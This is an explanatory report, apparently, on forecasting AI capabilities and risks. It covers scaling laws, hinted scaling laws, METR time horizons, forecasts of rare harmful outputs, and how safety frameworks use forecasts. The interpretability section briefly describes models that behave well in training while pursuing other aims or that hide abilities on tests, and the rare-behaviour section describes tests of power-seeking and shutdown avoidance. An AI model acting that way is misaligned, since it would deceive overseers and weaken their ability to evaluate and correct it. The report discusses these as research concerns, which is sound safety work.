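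Snell's team tested the method on four tasks, using partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. When the team removed the most capable of the small models, they could still predict the jump on MMLU and GSM8K with about a quarter of the compute the jump required, and on the other two tasks with about half.

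A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly loose. On the OpenEuroLLM curve described earlier, this corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in compute, so a prediction that counts as successful could be off by nearly as much as the fourfold warning it provides. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a factor of four falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which covered problems the small models could already sometimes solve.

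They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems that Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the time. Their method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size, so they could not check the forecast.

The same method can help a developer choose training data. Snell's team correctly predicted which of two data sets would produce the ability on MMLU at a higher loss, without using the larger models in the forecast.

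### Using worked solutions and partial runs

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given an expert's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) based a forecast on this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They gave a model worked solutions and recorded 80 statistics about its predictions, such as how often the expert's next word was among the model's five most likely. Some statistics gave extra weight to rare words or to points where the model was uncertain.

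The team used the method to predict the final test scores of a model with 7 billion parameters from a point about one-eighteenth of the way through its training. On ten tests, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The new method was the most accurate on five tests, but at least one of the simpler forecasts was more accurate on each of the other five.

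Patel and colleagues had more success predicting which of 25 data sets would produce the best model. Using tiny models that took about 1/100,000 of the final model's compute, they ranked more than 85% of pairs of data sets correctly. They needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach similar accuracy with ordinary test scores. Ranking data sets is easier than predicting scores because an error that affects all the data sets equally doesn't change their order.

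In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict test scores. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, each with results on 66 tests. The network takes a new model's scores over the first 20% of its run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

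The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the standard S-curve linking loss to accuracy. The S-curve did worse even though Hu's team gave it the true loss at every later point, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with ranges that should have contained 80% of the results containing 78%.

Both methods can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they produce forecasts only after the run has begun. Neither team showed that it could predict a much larger model's score from a series of small models before training the larger one. Patel's extrapolation also used only one model's training history.

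### Hinted scaling laws

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford published *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which describes a method for forecasting larger models' test scores from small models that fail almost completely. They made a test gradually easier until even the small models scored above zero, then measured how far this help could substitute for training compute.

The amount of help is the hint level, H. At H = 0, the model takes the original test. The team tried three ways of helping:

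- **Truncation.** The model sees the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking.** The model sees the whole solution with some words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, influences each word. The program multiplies the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens by H, adds them to the smaller model's own scores and picks a token from the combined result.

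For the first two methods, the team removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not simply copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level and, at any given level, with the size of the model. More help acted much like more training. The team described both effects with one S-shaped curve:

S(C,H) = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃

S is the expected score and C is training compute. For families of models without a proper ladder, the team used the number of parameters instead of compute. A is the highest score the curve can reach and B is the lowest. F is a floor, and the score stays at F until the curve rises above it. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the exchange rate, meaning the number of tenfold increases in compute that have the same effect as one unit of hint.

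The table uses invented values, with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8, a ceiling of 100% and no floor.

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 10²² FLOP | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

A forecaster who has trained only the two smallest models can see from their rows that adding 0.25 to the hint level helps as much as using ten times the compute. The second model scores 27% at H = 0.5, so a model with a hundred times its compute should score 27% with no hint. Without the hints, the forecaster would have only scores of 0.1% and 0.7%, which they probably couldn't distinguish from noise.

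The main test used the Delphi ladder and GSM8K. Delphi's smaller models scored between 0.5% and 2%, and only models trained with at least 10²² FLOP scored clearly higher. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could see the worked solutions. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers forecast the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of its actual score, 25.9%. The forecast from an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low. Including models of up to 10²² FLOP in that fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

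No earlier method had extrapolated this far, by a factor of 1,000, on a test the small models could barely do. The result held up reasonably well when the team used different models for the fit. Across nine sets of models, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

The team also tried truncation and masking on four families of released models, using competition mathematics problems and a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from experts. Across these tests and the Delphi results, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The average of the two hinted forecasts missed by 3 points.

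The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the ordinary curve was simple, with only two constants, and often had almost nothing to fit. The researchers also chose the shape of their own curve after seeing how models of every size behaved. They left the large models out of each fit, but did not register the forecasts before those models existed. Only Delphi was a true ladder with one recipe, so the thousandfold result depends on one series of models, one test and one large model.

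To make the predictions this accurate, the team also had to train extra copies of most of the small models from different random starting points and average their scores. With only one copy at each size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

The need for worked solutions or a stronger teacher is a more serious restriction. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for the other tests the team had leading AI models write them and kept only those that reached the right answer. They used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed a correct solution for each. A forecaster can therefore use hints to predict when a small model's successors will manage something that a person or another model has already done, but hints are much harder to apply to a task that nobody has solved.

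Logit mixing requires a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the model under test, and most model families divide text differently. But when the team used a larger model from the same family as the teacher, the forecasts were poor. They did not try any of the hinting methods on safety tests, although they suggest that a hint could replay the start of a successful attempt at a long task and let the model finish it.

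### How often score forecasts fail

Most of these results come from tests on which scores rise smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a standard adjustment to the loss. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

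Lourie's team also found that a trend could change with the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the team measured their loss on web pages. When the team measured loss on computer code instead, one collection appeared much better than the other. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection appeared better.

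Trends also differed between studies. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell as models grew in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which trained models on some of the same data but used a different number of answer choices. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% figure depends on which tasks the earlier study included, and a task that doesn't follow a straight line can still be predictable with another curve. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve. Hinted scaling laws are one such method, at least for predicting jumps in scores, but they offer no obvious help with tasks on which larger models do worse.

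Krajewski's team got accurate forecasts on all twelve of their tests. They probably did better than the 39% success rate because they used popular tests, trained every model with one recipe and excluded models that scored near chance. A company planning its next model can also choose tests whose scores have been predictable in the past, but someone worried about a particular ability can't choose tests this way.

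### When the recipe changes

Almost every successful forecast above depends on the large model being trained in much the same way as the small ones. When Hu and colleagues applied ordinary S-curves to models that differed in design, training data and size, the errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the familiar models. Their neural network predicted these models' scores more accurately, but it also learned from past training runs.

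Developers change their training recipes constantly, and the largest recent change was in post-training. Around the start of 2025, they began releasing reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how this change affected one forecasting method. AI judges compared pairs of models by their written answers to tests that had become too easy for scores to tell the models apart. The researchers calibrated the judges on existing models, then used them to predict the capabilities of models released about six months later.

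The method generally worked, even for models more capable than any in the calibration set. But when judges had been calibrated before reasoning models appeared, they underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models released in early 2025. The new kind of training seems to have caused this failure, since higher capability alone did not.

A forecaster can account for a known change in post-training by fitting a separate curve to the new method, as Khatri's team did for reinforcement learning, but can't do this for a technique invented after the forecast. Developers adopt new techniques mostly because they raise scores, so forecasts based on the old methods will tend to be too low. A company planning a product would welcome a model that was better than predicted, but a safety team would have had too little warning.

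## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast?

No developer appears to have published a curve, fitted to its own smaller models, that predicts a large model's score on a test of cyber capabilities, biological capabilities or autonomy (working for long periods without human help). Forecasters have had more success predicting when the best models from any developer will reach a given level, and estimating how often a finished model will do something harmful once a great many people use it. A developer can't use either kind of forecast to determine, before training starts, whether a particular model will be dangerous.

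### Why these abilities are harder to forecast

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. A model may score well on these only because it knows what is in textbooks. A forecaster could therefore predict the score exactly without knowing how dangerous the model would be.

Serious attacks can also take days or weeks, and tests of that length are expensive to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take a skilled person. When it enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

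A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model scored about 33%, while the best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. Anyone forecasting dangerous capabilities therefore also has to guess what scaffold a skilled attacker will build for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

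Hints can reveal progress in models that fail a test completely, but they require worked solutions or a teacher that can already do the task. A worked solution to a weapons problem is itself dangerous, so a laboratory that wrote one could share it with very few people, and hardly anyone could check the forecast. No method can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure, such as predicting reoffending, which Ganguli's team got models trained for other purposes to do.

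### The worst case and the average

A company planning a product can rely on averages, but a safety team can't, because one dangerous ability arriving later than forecast doesn't make up for another arriving earlier. Suppose a developer tracks 20 dangerous abilities, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing its threshold earlier than forecast. The probability that at least one does so is 64%.

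Product and security teams need different parts of the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects a planned model to complete 5% of simulated attacks, with a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is above 20%. The product team can plan around 5%, but the security team has to check whether its protections would hold at 20%, then allow for better scaffolds and attackers who try many times.

Most forecasting studies report the typical error, which is useful to the product team. Hinted scaling laws, for example, had a median error of 4.3 percentage points. But to bound the worst case, a forecaster needs to know how large the rare misses are and whether those forecasts were too high or too low. Few studies include enough forecasts to show this.

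### Forecasts from smaller models

A forecast of hacking skills from a scaling ladder would be especially useful for safety because the developer would have it before paying to train the large model. Published forecasts from ladders instead cover loss, exam results, school mathematics or short programming problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggests that accurate score forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models become dangerous, but it does not attempt this.

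Pimpale's team came closer by forecasting scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises designed to represent real cybersecurity work. But they predicted them from models' release dates, partly because most leading developers no longer disclose training compute. In tests on ordinary benchmarks, their most accurate methods also used dates.

Developers may have private curves. They have reason not to publish them, since a curve that shows when a model will become good at hacking also shows competitors how quickly the developer's recipe improves with scale. But a private curve would be as hard to extrapolate as a public one if the small models all scored near zero.

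### METR's time horizons

Without a ladder, a forecaster can plot the abilities of the best models against the date and extend the trend. The most widely used measure for this is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve like this one:

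P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours succeeds 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 32-hour tasks. An attacker who can make several attempts would care about the longer tasks, so a 50% horizon may understate the danger.

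The horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continues for another year, the horizon will grow tenfold to about 270 hours. At the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would reach only about 90 hours.

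One forecast that stayed close to the long-run trend, rather than the recent one, soon looked too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

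The November figure of 27 hours is nevertheless close to her original median. If the February figure of 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. The new tasks may be harder than earlier ones of the same length, or the February figure may have been too high. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough to distinguish the best models.

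The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if, for example, METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

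Some known errors bias the horizons in opposite directions. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out no change or a cut of up to 60%.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can make it much harder for AI or barely harder at all. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who fits a straight line to progress through the easier range may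 overestimate how fast progress will continue.

The trend is also less informative about work that is hard to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how AI performs inside two companies. Extrapolations of METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam inferred those horizons from a general index of capability rather than from METR's measurements of the same models, so the conversion may account for some of the gap.

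Hacking resembles the software tasks on which models have improved fastest, because a hacker knows at once whether an intrusion has worked. But developing a biological weapon involves slow experiments and ambiguous results, so a software trend is probably a poor guide to how quickly models will improve at it.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few forecasts of agents' abilities that can be compared with what happened. In February 2025 they predicted test scores for January 2026 in two steps. They first fitted a straight line relating the leading models' release dates to their Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating Elo ratings to scores on each test.

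They chose this method after trying six on 38 older models. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. But some of the test periods were only about two months long, so these results were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast would be over a year.

For SWE-bench Verified, the team predicted 54% with a simple scaffold (the software around the model) and 87% with the best one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the higher forecast. The leading models scored about 74% with the minimal scaffold that SWE-bench's developers maintain, 20 points above the lower forecast. AI developers had trained their models to work as agents, so the models needed much less help from the scaffold.

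On Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems it attempted, given ten tries at each. Extra tries raise a score, so the comparison isn't exact, but the hacking forecasts were probably too low. Pimpale's team had warned that they might be underestimating progress because their method didn't account for reasoning models.

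The uncertainty was also large. The team expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A security team would struggle to schedule its work around a window that wide. The forecasts also depended heavily on the assumed scaffold. The team expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with the best scaffolds, but not until January 2028 with a simple one.

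Trends over time are useful to a government deciding when to have defences ready, because it needs to know when anyone will have a dangerous capability. They are less useful to a developer deciding how to guard one training run, because its next model may be well ahead of or behind the trend.

### Rare behaviour across many uses

A model can pass every safety test and still do harm after release, because developers test it on thousands of queries and the public may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a much smaller sample of queries.

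The team started from the fact that a query which fails to produce a harmful reply might succeed on another try. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. For a specific harmful sentence, the team could calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, which let them measure chances far too small to find by sampling.

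Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, can be used to extrapolate from them. Engineers use it to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be from a few decades of river records. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the extremes approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel, after transforming each probability p into the score −log(−log p). Under that assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

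The team fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the line implies

−log Q(n) = K·n^(−k)

where K and k are positive constants. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming results has the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries.

In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the left-hand side by 0.75. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could measure the values in the first two rows and forecast the rest.

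| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one produces the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

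Across all the settings, including samples of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which implies that the remaining forecasts missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually good, but a developer can't treat a single forecast as an upper limit.

The method's errors tended to be on the safer side. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to the scores of the whole sample. That curve describes typical queries well, but this helps little when the danger comes from exceptional ones.

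A model can also be risky even if each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. The team's forecasts of this combined risk, made from samples of 1,000 queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half that of the simpler method.

Real users don't need one exact sentence, so the team also ran a smaller test in which any reply containing a key piece of information counted, which required sampling many replies to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query in a larger set would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model different instructions about its role and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. Their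 forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 when no instruction in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%.

All of these tests drew the small and large samples from the same source. Attackers change their queries in response to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it, so the most dangerous query after release may be a kind the sample doesn't contain. The tests also extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require a factor of a million.

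Later work has made the estimates easier to compute but has not settled that question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the risk of each query, then uses extreme-value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries. In one test, the researchers wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and used 30% of the set to forecast the risk from the other 70%, so the forecast covered only about twice as many queries as the sample.

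### How well people have forecast AI progress

Researchers can also ask people for forecasts. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested early Gemini models for skills such as persuasion, hacking and copying themselves to other computers. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would score highly on these tests. The median forecasts ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

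Most people who have forecast AI progress since then have expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

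Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted scores of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous ability, a safety team relying on Todd's forecast would have been about three years late.

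Todd gives two reasons for these errors. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend turned out to be right. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who look for a large change in the score will tend to notice such progress late.

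Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over most AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

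Todd's scoring covers one period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone who expected rapid change would have scored well. Most of the questions were about mathematics, programming and revenue, so the results don't show how well people forecast dangerous abilities. They still give a safety team reason to prepare for capabilities to arrive earlier than the median forecast.

### Signals inside the model

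Researchers may be able to detect an ability inside a network before the model can use it. The induction indicator described in the previous section provided advance warning equal to about 15% of the training run. If the same proportion held for a four-month run, a developer would have about 18 days' notice. That would be enough time to pause the run or restrict access to it, but probably not to rebuild the company's security.

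In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed mechanistic interpretability as a safety tool, including the search for internal precursors of new abilities. They argue that behavioural tests can miss sophisticated failures, such as a model that behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Internal evidence could be especially valuable in such cases, because a model that conceals an ability on a test must still have the internal mechanisms for it.

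Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that the current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information inside a network. A model may contain facts about a toxin, for example, without being able to combine them into a workable plan. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding, and attackers using the same techniques to exploit a model.

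Researchers knew what to look for before induction appeared in a new model because they had already studied many models that could do it. There are no such models to study for a dangerous ability that has never appeared before. Researchers might instead look for the ability's components, such as keeping track of a long plan, but many harmless tasks need the same components, so false alarms would be common.

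### What outsiders can forecast

The methods differ in how much access a forecaster needs and how early the forecast can arrive.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | Who can make it | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from smaller models | A ladder trained with the planned recipe | The developer | Before training |
| Trend over time | Release dates and scores of earlier models | Anyone | Months or years before training |
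| Internal signal | Copies of the model saved during training | The developer, or anyone if those copies are public | During training |
| Rare behaviour in use | The finished model and realistic queries | The developer, or an outsider at greater cost | After training |

Only the first could let a developer forecast, before training begins, what its planned model is likely to do. Outsiders can't make that forecast without the developer's help. They can fit curves to a public ladder such as Delphi, but those curves describe Delphi's training recipe, which may differ from the developer's. Outsiders can apply the method of Jones and colleagues to a released model by sampling replies, but this takes far more compute than reading token probabilities. They would also have to guess what people ask the model, while the developer has records of real conversations.

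Outsiders with special access may still be unable to publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers couldn't check much of the evidence for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

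## How do safety frameworks and laws use forecasts?

Few rules require a developer to act on a forecast of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first safety framework included several such requirements, but the company has since removed most of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used scaling laws mainly to decide when to retest their models, and later moved away from that practice. The European Union asks developers to estimate when their models will reach a higher level of risk, but doesn't require them to act on the estimate.

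### Forecasts in OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were all medium or below, and continue developing it only if they were all high or below.

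OpenAI's reason for forecasting was practical. Stronger security takes time to build, so the company had to start before it had a dangerous model. It promised sustained research into how dangerous capabilities change with scale. A dedicated team would forecast changes in risk and report every month to the company's leaders, its board and a group of internal safety advisers. The team would also test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.)

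Three rules applied if a model had reached a risk level or was "forecasted to reach" it:

- For high risk, OpenAI would strengthen its security against theft of the model.
- For high risk, it would also withhold the model from release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium.
- For critical risk, it would need enough safeguards to bring the risk down to high before making the model more capable.

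In each case, the deadline was when the model reached the level. If OpenAI had forecast in January that a model would reach high risk in June, it would have had to finish the security work by June but could have kept training in the meantime. The forecast mattered most for security because that work has to start early, while a ban on release makes little difference before the model is finished.

OpenAI also described a hypothetical case in which it would respond more strictly. Its team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models, updates its scaling estimates, and projects that a model will reach critical cyber risk by the time its training ends in six months. The safety advisers conduct a fast-track review of the forecast, and the chief executive agrees with them. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at "high" or below, although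 the general rule would have let it continue for most of those six months.

The example shows how a forecast could stop a training run. In it, OpenAI can project cyber capabilities from scaling trends, but no developer appears to have published such a projection for its own models. OpenAI also called its definitions of the risk levels speculative, so both the forecast and the threshold would have been uncertain.

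### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced the beta version in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and has only two levels, High and Critical. In 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
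|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how dangerous capabilities scale | Promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | At a chosen point, if forecasts and threat models justify it | Possible, but with no fixed schedule |
| Forecast of high risk | Triggers security and release rules | No explicit trigger, but work on safeguards starts if a model seems likely to reach the level | No trigger |
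| Forecast of critical risk | Triggers limits on development | Triggers extra safeguards during development | No trigger |
| Reporting of forecasts | Monthly | No fixed schedule | Not mentioned |

The 2025 version keeps the words "forecasted to reach" only for Critical capabilities. A model that OpenAI expects to reach that level needs extra safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, and said it would halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had decided. It's unclear whether a forecast alone would trigger the halt.

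In 2023, OpenAI promised to test a model after each doubling of effective compute, whether or not anyone expected a problem. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tests a model partway through development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If a forecast is too low, OpenAI may therefore skip the test that would have revealed the mistake.

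OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the 2025 version, including a lower priority for safety drills. It did not list the removal of the doubling rule or of the research on scaling trends. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". It gave this as a reason to build automated tests that it could run frequently. This is probably also why it dropped the doubling rule, which misses gains from post-training and better scaffolds.

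That is a good argument for adding another trigger, but a weaker argument for removing the old one, because large training runs such as GPT-6 Astra's still happen.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on forecasts least. OpenAI defines three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and tests models against them before release, but doesn't estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Every six months, OpenAI will also consider whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, but it may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception depends on OpenAI's release schedule rather than its capability forecasts.

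### How effective compute works

A rule based on raw compute would miss improvements in algorithms and data. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with half the compute, it can train a better model with the same compute as before. Effective compute is meant to count these improvements as well as raw compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a model's effective compute relative to a baseline model. A new model has K times the baseline's effective compute if it improves on the baseline's performance on relevant tasks by as much as training the baseline with K times the compute would have. The definition applies to models straight after the main stage of training.

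Suppose a developer measures performance by loss, and its scaling law has a floor c and an exponent of −β. The baseline has loss L₁ and the new model has loss L₂. Then

K = ((L₁ − c) / (L₂ − c))^(1/β)

In the example used earlier to explain loss forecasts, the floor was 1.7 nats, β was 0.05 and the full run reached a loss of 2.00. A new model with a loss of 1.98 would have

K = (0.30 / 0.28)^20 ≈ 4

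If the developer had used only twice as much actual compute, the better recipe would account for the other factor of two.

A fourfold increase in effective compute therefore corresponds to only a 1% fall in loss, which makes K hard to measure precisely. If the new model's measured loss were wrong by 0.005 nats, K would come out at 2.8 or 5.7 instead of 4. Using the slightly wrong curve from the same example, which had a floor of 1.6, would also change K, to about 3.6.

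Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of data relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as code and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure. Google DeepMind's definition of effective compute also uses scaling laws to combine compute, model size, data and algorithmic progress into one number. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. This matches Hoffmann's square-root rule for planning training runs, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

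A safety rule based on effective compute thus depends on a measure used for planning. The developer needs a scaling law to calculate K, and can use the same law to judge whether a better recipe is worth adopting. The rule also has the same main weakness as loss forecasts. A developer can use it to tell that a model has improved as much as it would have with four times the compute, but not whether the model has gained a dangerous ability. Developers used the rule only to decide when to look for one.

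### From fixed multiples to regular reports

Companies chose different multiples, and most of them also set a time limit to catch improvements made after the main stage of training.

| Framework | Increase in effective compute that triggers tests | Other triggers |
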